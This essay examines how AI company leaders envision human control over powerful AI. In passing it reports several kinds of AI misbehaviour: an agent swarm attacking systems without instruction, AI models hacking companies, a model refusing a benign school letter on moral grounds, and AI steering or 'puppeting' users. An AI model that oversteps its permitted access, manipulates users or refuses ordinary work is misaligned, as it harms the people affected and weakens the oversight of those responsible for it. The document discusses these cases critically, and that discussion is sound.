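Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI works like a good employee, completing tasks on its own and asking when instructions are unclear. This implies that someone else sets the goals, but Amodei says little about who that is until he discusses politics.

Amodei thinks extra intelligence stops helping when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The limits he lists include slow experiments, human laws and habits, missing data, chaotic systems and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, including some of the human ones, as long as it stays within ethical bounds. For example, it might help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. But rules about clinical trials are also human decisions,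 so an AI that finds a way around them may speed up a cure while weakening human control.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that talent is the bottleneck and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He guesses that the gains would include cures for nearly all infectious diseases, a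 fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a lifespan of 150 years.

The AI would direct much of this research, telling humans which experiments to run as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Humans would do some of the manual work, volunteer for trials and decide which drugs to approve. Few people will care who chose the goal of curing cancer. A lifespan of 150 years is more contentious because it would also affect people who never asked for it, for example by allowing a judge appointed for life at fifty to keep the post for a century.

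Amodei expects similar progress in neuroscience. Most mental illness would be curable, drugs could help with a quick temper or poor concentration, and people could have more moments of love, awe and inspiration. Individuals would mostly set these goals themselves, and they would also control their weight, appearance and reproduction. The difficult case is an "AI coach" that studies how someone deals with other people and helps her become the best version of herself. Somebody has to decide which version is best, and if the coach decides, its goals may replace hers.

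Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend more on human decisions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from the spread of new technology and half from better economic decisions. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's output of about $2,000 per person would grow to roughly $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level when he wrote. The better decisions would come from "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He does not want governments to hand their economic policy to an AI that plans everything, and he wants poor countries to choose for themselves whether to use AI this way. But by his figures, a government that dismissed its AI finance minister would give up half its growth. Voters could still insist on the dismissal, but few politicians would want to campaign for it.

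### A coalition that holds the lead

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, since it would also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the strong position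 they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Only some humans are in charge in this plan. The coalition's governments set the terms, in close cooperation with the companies that build the AI. People outside the coalition can hope that their governments accept its offer, but they have no say in the terms. Voters inside the coalition have more influence. Amodei does not explain who prevails if a government and a company disagree. His own company has since clashed with the US Department of War, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in his blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

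A permanent advantage would also be a problem for collective control, because if nobody could ever challenge the coalition, everyone's freedom would depend on its members remaining democracies. The coalition also has to win a race, so it has the same reason as Buterin's two generals to let its AIs make decisions that nobody checks. Amodei later answered that a lead of a few years would give democracies time to be careful.

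Amodei was still defending an alliance of democracies in June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's critical article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the alliance as Cold War logic and pointed out that he treats the state as both a protector and a possible tyrant.

Amodei hopes AI will help citizens of democracies find common ground, make judges less biased without replacing them, and get people the public services they are entitled to. Dissidents elsewhere could carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. These uses of AI would strengthen collective control, because people would still make the decisions and would understand them better. But an AI that could persuade a population to stop obeying a dictator might be as dangerous as Bostrom's super-persuader, and people would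 need some way to tell whether it was helping or manipulating them.

### People who refuse

Some people will turn down what AI offers, as some now refuse vaccines. Amodei fears that those least able to make good decisions will reject technology that would help them decide better, fall further behind, and become a "dystopian underclass". He doesn't think it is ethical to coerce them and would rather improve their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He suspects the problem will fade because most people who complain about a technology eventually adopt it.

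Amodei would respect a refusal, but he treats it as a mistake to correct. That is reasonable if someone has heard a false rumour about a vaccine, but it makes less sense for a woman who knows that an anti-ageing drug is safe and still wants to grow old as her mother did, because learning more biology would give her no reason to change her mind. Even if nobody forces her to take the drug, she may find it hard to live as she wants in a society that has reorganised its careers, pensions and families around people who live to 150.

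Amodei is less sympathetic to refusals by whole societies. He notes that people tend to adopt technologies when they can choose individually, while technologies that struggle to gain adoption, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. He blames regulation and misplaced fears for holding back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Some of those decisions may have been foolish, but people with collective control must be able to refuse a technology together, even when an expert thinks they are wrong.

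Individuals also couldn't refuse some of his cures the way they can refuse an injection. Malaria, for example, could be fought with a gene drive, an engineered gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes and could wipe them out. Amodei likes such methods because they need only one or a few centralised actions, whereas a treatment campaign has to reach millions of people one by one.

### Work that an AI could do better

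Even if people have health, wealth and democracy, they may still wonder what to do with themselves. Amodei thinks it is very likely a mistake to believe that a task becomes meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to get better at a video game or faster at cycling up a mountain, and he doesn't mind that others are far better at both.

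This is convincing for cycling but less so for nursing. A typical nurse isn't the best in the world either, but her patients still need her because the best nurse works somewhere else. An AI that runs in millions of copies could be at every bedside, and the nurse would then lose her practical contribution.

Amodei accepts that people may get some meaning from the economic value they produce, but says they also enjoy many activities that produce none. He adds that they could still spend years on something very difficult, as they do now when they start a research project, try to become a Hollywood actor or found a company. These projects are less like cycling, one of his examples of a hobby, than he suggests, because someone who founds a company usually hopes that other people will want what it sells.

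He also compares people today with hunter-gatherers, who might have thought that life without hunting would be meaningless. They would have been wrong, and people who cannot imagine life without jobs may be wrong too. But the hunter-gatherers' descendants found other work that people needed. Their history shows that people can change what they contribute, but it doesn't show that they can live meaningfully with nothing to contribute, as they may have to in Amodei's future.

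Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. This is plausible, and relationships don't require anyone to be economically useful. But a story in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a reason to doubt that they are safe from AI. He writes that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. He tells the story to show that people's wish for a human touch may not save many jobs. But if people come to prefer AI when they are ill or unhappy, they may also need their friends and relatives less.

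### An economy in which AI rewards people

Amodei finds it harder to say how people will make a living. In the short term, he expects them to keep their jobs, because if AI does 90% of a job, people can do much more of the other 10%. Even when AI is better at everything, humans may still have work because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that trading with someone who is worse at everything can be worthwhile if it frees up time for something more valuable.

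The principle does not guarantee a decent wage. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $10,000, and it can do in one second what takes a human an hour. Hiring the human for an hour saves the AI one second, which is worth about $2.78, so it would pay her at most that much. If it takes the AI more than a second to explain the task and check her work, it will not hire her at all. Amodei warned in 2026 that even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worthwhile.

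Society would then need another way to share out wealth. In 2024 Amodei suggested a large basic income, although he suspected this would be only a small part of the solution. He also imagined a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give humans huge amounts of resources based on what the AIs think makes sense to reward, a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He gave this idea a single sentence and warned that all his suggestions have "tons of possible problems", so it is speculation. But nothing else in the essay goes as far in letting machines decide what people get.

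Like the subjects of Tegmark's benevolent dictator, humans in this economy would be rich only because machines chose to provide for them. They would be better off than those subjects in some ways, since there would be several AIs instead of one, nobody would have to wear a bracelet that could kill them, and people might still elect their own governments.

In another way, Amodei's AIs might interfere more than the dictator. The dictator lets people live in luxury as long as they obey its rules, but the AIs in this economy would reward people for particular kinds of behaviour. If they thought gardening deserved a reward and poetry didn't, a lot of poets would take up gardening without being forced to. A generous basic income would help, because people could afford to ignore the AIs' preferences.

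Amodei's condition that the judgement derive from human values does not rule out a dictatorship. Tegmark's dictator arguably meets it, because its definition of human flourishing starts from the preferences that evolution gave people. The condition also does not specify whose values count. People disagree about whether somebody deserves a reward for raising five children, praying or winning at chess, so they would need a fair way to settle such disagreements.

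People's values also change. If the AIs always used the values of the people alive when the system began, later generations would have to live by their ancestors' preferences. If they instead kept updating those values, they might learn from values they had shaped themselves. After a century of rewards for gardening, people might sincerely admire gardeners, and the AIs could take this as evidence that they had been right to reward gardening. People would need some protected way to form and express opinions without affecting their income.

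Competition could weaken the AIs' commitment as well. An AI that gave less to humans could invest more and grow faster than its rivals, so the most generous AIs would tend to fall behind unless a law bound them all. If humans can change that law, and the AIs obey even when they think the change is foolish, the system is a welfare state with very capable officials. If humans can't change it, the system is a cared-for outcome, even if the AIs understand human values perfectly.

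### Two readings of Banks

Amodei ends the essay with *The Player of Games*, one of Banks's novels about the Culture, the society whose humans Buterin calls pets. A man from the Culture travels to a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through a battle game so complex that players' strategies tend to reflect their political and philosophical outlook. The man defeats the emperor at the game, and Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values can win even in a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition.

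Amodei thinks something similar happens in real life, because the Culture's values are the sum of many small decisions that are hard to argue against. Nearly everyone agrees that children should not die of a preventable disease, and from there it is easy to argue that every child deserves the same protection and that people should work together to provide it. People also tend to think they should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives. He believes such intuitions tend to lead eventually to the rule of law and democracy, and that AI could help humanity get there sooner.

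Amodei uses the series to ask which values will win, while Buterin uses it to ask who will make the decisions afterwards. The Culture could defeat every empire in the galaxy while its humans remained pets. The plot of the novel also supports Buterin more than Amodei's summary suggests, because the player has little autonomy even if his win at the game is a victory for cooperation and autonomy. One of the Culture's machines blackmails him into making the trip, and he learns only afterwards that he was part of a plan to bring down the empire.

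Amodei's optimism about values also fits awkwardly with his section on governance, where he says that liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely to triumph and wants the coalition to have military superiority. He could reply that good values tend to prevail over centuries but could easily lose in the next decade. However, that tendency emerged when societies depended on people's cooperation, and it may not continue once they depend on machines.

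### What changed in January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* covers the risks that *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly left out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. A national security adviser would want to know what they intended and who controlled them.

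Amodei believes that AI could turn against humans, but he disagrees with people who think this is inevitable. He says they assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models have a complicated mix of humanlike motives. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, objected that these people argue carefully for this single-mindedness rather than assuming it without saying so. If the commenter is right, Amodei's hopes for a good future depend on solving a harder problem than he thinks.

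Amodei is less reassuring about who controls the AI than he was in 2024. He worries most that the Chinese Communist Party will use AI to seize or entrench power. He then lists, in descending order of concern, the democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He admits that the last is awkward for him to say as the head of an AI company, but warns that such a company could use its products to brainwash its enormous number of users.

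Amodei shares Buterin's worry about rulers who no longer need people to carry out their orders, and fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones. He therefore argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers it entirely illegitimate for democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. In 2024 he mainly asked which countries should lead, but he now also asks how many people within a country would have to agree before it could use its AI.

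Amodei has also changed how he thinks about work. The first essay treats job loss as a threat to people's income and perhaps their sense of purpose. In the second, job loss also threatens democracy, which he thinks depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If a small group owned the AI and no longer needed anyone's labour, ordinary people could lose their influence over government even if they could still vote. People's economic contribution therefore matters for collective control, even if they can find meaning without it.

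Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and proposes higher taxes on the rich. He tells billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning would only persuade billionaires who could not defend themselves against a mob, and he has just explained that a few people might soon command an army of drones. The tax would therefore have to come while ordinary people still had some leverage.

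### A good life without freedom

Near the end of the essay, Amodei describes a fear close to Buterin's, although he does not mention pets. He asks whether people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches their every move and tells them exactly what to do and say. This would lead to "a 'good' life but one that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment".

In this passage, Amodei is asking what might go wrong, not making a prediction. He also asks whether an AI might invent a new religion or people might become addicted to talking to AI. He puts "good" in quotation marks without explaining why. He may mean that such a life isn't really good for the person living it, because freedom and achievement are part of wellbeing, or that it is good for her but lacks something else that matters. Either way, he thinks a life can go well by ordinary standards and still be a bad outcome.

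He is concerned more with personal autonomy and achievement than with collective control. Everyone in a democracy might be a puppet of their AI, although the democracy would not mean much if the AIs also told people how to vote.

Amodei thinks ordinary business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions" could be enough to cause this, without anyone seizing power. For example, a shy man might ask his AI what to say on a first date. It goes well, so he asks again before a job interview, and later when he argues with his mother. The AI's advice is always better than his own idea, so he willingly follows it each time, and eventually he stops having ideas.

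The AI coach from the first essay could turn into this puppeteer without any change in the technology. Amodei does not say where helpful coaching ends, but he thinks an AI should serve its users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. He hopes Anthropic's written principles for Claude will help it do so. A model that followed them well might refuse to tell the man what to say and instead encourage him to work it out for himself. That would be better than puppeteering, but the AI would be deciding how much independence was good for him.

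### Who controls the speed

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same thing, and if all democracies stopped, autocracies would carry on.

By September he was arguing that companies must slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

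The essay sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Development would continue, but more slowly. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could learn a lot from today's models.

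Most of his argument is about safety, but he adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and needs time for public debate. People cannot collectively decide on a change if it happens before they understand it. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* he had already written that people can handle only so much change at once. Even with more time, though, the public would have only indirect influence under his plan, because evaluators, companies and governments would be the ones to act.

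Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He thought Amodei already had too much power. Governments were not eager to regulate the industry themselves. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

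In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws to slow down recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Regulators could extend the wait. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and saw it as a way for humans to remain active in AI development. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

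A waiting period gives humans a chance to notice a problem but no power to act on it, so another of Amodei's proposals matters more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Voters would then have a government that could act, though they would still depend on experts to tell them when it should.

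Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Advice from a competitor

Amodei's company stands to gain from the technology he warns about. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a positioning statement that presented Anthropic as the responsible company in a gold rush it was helping to lead. When he called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf believed it was winning the AI race. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also noted the tension between warning about AI and raising money to build it. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, after it had repeatedly told investors it would have to balance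 safety against its commercial interests.

A slowdown that applied to everyone could benefit the leading company, because its rivals would have less chance to overtake it. But delays also cost the leader money, and Amodei had voluntarily described the dangers of AI companies, including his own. His commercial position is a reason to check his proposals carefully, especially those that affect who makes decisions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

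Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Nathan Calvin's complaints that the company uses Claude for a growing share of its own AI research, has abandoned a commitment to stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risks, and shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

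The dispute also concerns Anthropic's basic strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's good practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting the same practices. He admits that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

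In 2024 Amodei wrote that it was dangerous to view companies as shaping the world on their own. In his latest essay he promises that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Even if the promise is sincere, Anthropic would still decide when that point had come, unless lawmakers gave somebody else the power to stop the company.

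## What other AI developers say people will control

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk, whose companies make AI models and robots, have also described life with superintelligence. They say more about the benefits they promise people than about what people would decide, and much of what they say about decisions concerns each person's own life. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, have written rules for how their models should behave, and these rules are more specific than any of these visions.

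### What people would receive

Fortune (2024) quoted Elon Musk as saying that in a "benign" future, which he thought about 80% likely, probably nobody would have a job and everyone would have a "universal high income". In April 2026 he proposed that the US government pay this income by cheque. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduced his post, in which he argued that AI and robots would produce so many goods that the payments would not cause inflation. In the future Musk describes, people could have whatever they wanted, but in these remarks he does not mention anything they would decide.

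Musk sees a problem with the arrangement. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he asked whether people would want a future in which they got everything, "because it means that your job won't matter". Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* also quotes him as saying it is "less clear how we will find meaning" once work is optional. He is worried about people losing the chance to make a practical contribution, and a vote on how the robots are used would not restore it.

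In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but says people will still love their families and swim in lakes. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would, in his view, think modern jobs were fake, just games for people with plenty of food. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us and feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to the people who do them.

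The farmer would be wrong about many modern jobs, since people would soon go hungry if every lorry driver stopped work. Altman's future jobs might only feel important, like a round of golf in Bostrom's utopia, though the golfer knows that nobody needs her to play. Altman gives a reason to think some would be real, which is that people naturally care about other people and not much about machines. An audience that wants a human singer needs a human, but Amodei's story about his sister and Claude suggests that this preference may not last.

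Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a superintelligence of their own that helps them pursue their goals. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which he signed in July 2025, he rejects a plan he attributes to unnamed rivals, who would use superintelligence to automate "all valuable work" and leave humanity to live on a "dole". Musk's cheques seem similar to this dole, though Zuckerberg does not mention him.

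Meta published a much longer statement, *The Future is for Everyone*, in August 2026. It describes a future in which each person has an agent that works day and night on their health, finances, relationships and hobbies. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him and his eight-year-old daughter, orders the ingredients, and makes suggestions while they bake. He expects AI to create jobs over time, such as running a one-person toy design studio. He reasons that because computing power will always be limited, it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than to automate existing jobs. As with the argument from comparative advantage, people might still have work but earn too little to live on.

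*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a future with an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical care everywhere, and plentiful clean energy before 2040. Suleyman would mostly build systems that each excel in one field, rather than one that beats humans at everything, and he wants them to support human roles. His example is a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles it tried from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says human doctors solve about 20% at best. With a gap that large, a doctor who disagreed with the system about such a case would usually be wrong, so it is hard to see how her role in diagnosis would grow.

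### What a personal agent lets its user decide

Zuckerberg would leave the most decisions to individuals. Meta defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals rather than the company's. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. An agent that didn't refuse such requests on moral grounds could greatly increase personal autonomy. For example, a woman who wants to open a furniture workshop would have legal and financial help that only rich people can afford today.

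But an agent that sees through her glasses and makes suggestions all day could gradually change what she wants. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see her information. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Meta's current AI service can use nearly every interaction for training, although the company recently added an incognito mode. Privacy would not solve the whole problem, because an agent could still influence her without sharing her information with anyone.

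Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, Meta will have solved alignment. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. Altman calls them misaligned AI in his essay because they keep people scrolling in ways that override their long-term preferences. Billions of people use such feeds, including Meta's, so popularity is weak evidence that a product serves its users' goals.

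Meta's income makes this a practical concern. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that Zuckerberg's 2026 statement never mentions advertising, which brought the company $59.36 billion in one quarter. Advertisers pay to influence what people buy. If they also fund the free version of the agent, it may steer Zuckerberg's daughter toward a particular brand of flour.

### Who decides about the AI itself

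Even a perfectly loyal agent would not give its user a say over how companies build and govern AI. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, argues that equal access to an agent would not give people equal power, because a few companies would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He also objects to Zuckerberg's proposal to auction extra computing power, because auctions favour people with money over people in need. He adds that problems such as climate change require people to decide together, which they can't do just by each having a better assistant.

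Zuckerberg thinks people with equally capable agents would keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, she could win in court even when she was wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. This is plausible for trials, but a better lawyer does not give anyone a vote on the laws, which other people pass. Buterin's objection to a world of many competing AIs would also apply to these agents and their owners.

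One of Zuckerberg's examples shows how people can receive a lot without deciding much. Meta is building a huge data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and he reports that extra tax revenue gave teachers there a $50,000 bonus this year. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton cites a New York Times investigation which found that the project involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and that state officials held no public meeting before they unveiled the deal. The teachers may be delighted, but residents who wanted to refuse the data centre, or to bargain for something other than bonuses, had no chance to say so in time.

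Zuckerberg also recognises that an AI able to improve itself could upset the balance of power he envisions. He suggests that such an AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. With 1% of the world's computing power, it would then slightly outmatch everyone else combined (1 × 100 against 99 × 1). He wants companies to let AI improve itself enough to stay competitive, but to devote most of the available intelligence to people's own goals. This would work only if the AI's discoveries also reached the machines that serve everyone else. The companies would decide how to divide the computing power.

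As a check on himself, Zuckerberg is giving Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. He says it would be in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. However, he also describes Meta as a founder-controlled company, which means he has the votes to choose the board, and the public has no vote.

Altman promises more collective control than Zuckerberg. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wanted users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. Altman (2026) went further in *Our principles*, saying that democratic processes, not AI companies alone, should settle key decisions about AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. They want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI", an AI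 with broadly human-level abilities, and expect people's long-term role to include "deciding what is worth doing". In August, Altman told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

These statements cover both kinds of control, but they don't explain who would vote, on what, or whether OpenAI would have to obey the result. Altman also writes that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience". He promises to be open about when and why its principles change, but OpenAI, not the public, would make that decision.

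OpenAI's research plans make the missing details more urgent. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But they also hope that by March 2028 AI systems will do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress. So automation would come early to the work that most affects everyone else's future. They want these systems to remain accountable to people, but the people closest to the systems will be OpenAI's employees.

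The control Suleyman promises is mainly human control over machines. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would accept less capable AI to keep control. Suleyman admits that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers. He hopes that limiting an AI to one field and restricting its autonomy would make the problem easier. If he is right, somebody will always be able to switch the system off, but that person will probably work for Microsoft or one of its customers. Like Tegmark's enslaved god, this arrangement would not by itself give humanity collective control. Suleyman asks "who gets to judge" whether developers are serving humanity, and says he welcomes oversight. He also warns that developers of less safe systems may move faster, so he thinks companies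 and governments will have to coordinate.

### The rules companies write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and released a new version in January 2026. OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and last revised it in December 2025. Both companies use these documents in training, so the rules affect users more directly than an essay does.

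During the current period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of even its other ethical values. Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to help, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. OpenAI uses a chain of command in which its own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. The model should not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. It should not even try to benefit humanity unless told to, so a model that followed the rules could never make itself a benevolent dictator.

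Both documents also deal with concentrated power. In the constitution, Anthropic points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Buterin and Amodei both fear that rulers with robot armies would no longer have to worry about people refusing to cooperate. Anthropic's rule is meant to keep such refusals possible. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and rules out uses that undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life.

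If a soldier refuses an order, his general cannot retrain him to obey the next one. Anthropic could retrain Claude, and the constitution tells Claude not to undermine legitimate correction, because a model may turn out to have bad values and somebody must be able to fix it. But this means that a rule telling Claude to refuse an order protects the public from Anthropic only as long as Anthropic's internal safeguards hold or someone outside the company can enforce the rule.

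Some people who work on AI are wary of relying on written rules or good character. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens a blog for an OpenAI research team with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" can be trusted to restrain power. Ball speaks only for himself on the blog. An AI safety researcher goes further in Windows on Theory's post *All Watched Over* (2026). The researcher fears that the cost of ever larger AI systems will concentrate power in a few hands by default, and insists that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should be in charge of everyone else and that a model's good personality is no substitute for democracy.

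OpenAI has made a small attempt to involve the public. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and changed some of the spec's rules. This gave outsiders some influence, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

### A request that pits autonomy against wellbeing

It matters who writes these rules because some of them conflict. Suppose Ruth, a 71-year-old widow, talks to her AI assistant every evening. One night she tells it to keep her company but never again suggest that she ring her sister or join a club. Her request is legal and concerns her own life.

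Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, but also to care about their long-term wellbeing and not encourage reliance they would reject on reflection. OpenAI similarly gives users a lot of control over how its assistant behaves, but wants it to support their relationships with other people and avoid making them more isolated. If the assistant follows only one of these rules, it risks breaking the other.

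If the assistant obeys, Ruth may become lonelier. Brandtzaeg cites Stanford research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from chatbots reported lower wellbeing. This doesn't prove that the chatbots were to blame, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek it. If the assistant keeps bringing up her sister, it treats Ruth as though she can't run her own life. She may have nursed her husband for ten years and want some peace, or the sister may be horrible.

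Under Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, the agent's job is to help Ruth pursue her own goals, which suggests that it should do as she says. Suleyman wants companions that are "not afraid to push back in your best interests". Altman's distinction between short-term and long-term preferences would help only if the agent knew what Ruth would want after thinking it over, and she might still want to be left alone.

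A sensible assistant might ask Ruth once why she feels this way, then do as she asks, and mention other people again only if she seemed to be getting much worse. That would respect her autonomy most of the time. But in practice, a few people at an AI company will decide how much worse she must get before the assistant speaks up, and they will decide it for millions of lonely users. Ruth has some personal autonomy because she can change her assistant's settings or switch to a competitor, but she would need a share in collective control to have a say in the rule itself.

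### Whether the promises are marketing

Critics doubt that the companies mean what they promise. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements sound more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views but thought he was using the essay to reassure people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

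Zuckerberg has faced harsher criticism. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that Zuckerberg's policy recommendations closely match Meta's commercial interests. These policies include faster construction of data centres and legal protection for training AI on the output of a competitor's stronger model. Newton also reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that fight state regulation of AI. Laws are one of the few ways voters can control AI companies, so this spending weakens the claim that Meta wants to put power in people's hands.

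*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes two further responses. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said only Meta would benefit if everybody used its systems.

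The companies can reply that a promise may be both sincere and good for business. Zuckerberg is right that people are less likely to buy an agent they distrust, so Meta has some reason to make its agents trustworthy. Altman accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and his company has sometimes put caution ahead of speed. In August 2026 it delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security requirements. He could also say that designing a democracy is the job of governments, not companies. That is a fair answer, though less so from a company that pays to defeat laws written for that purpose.

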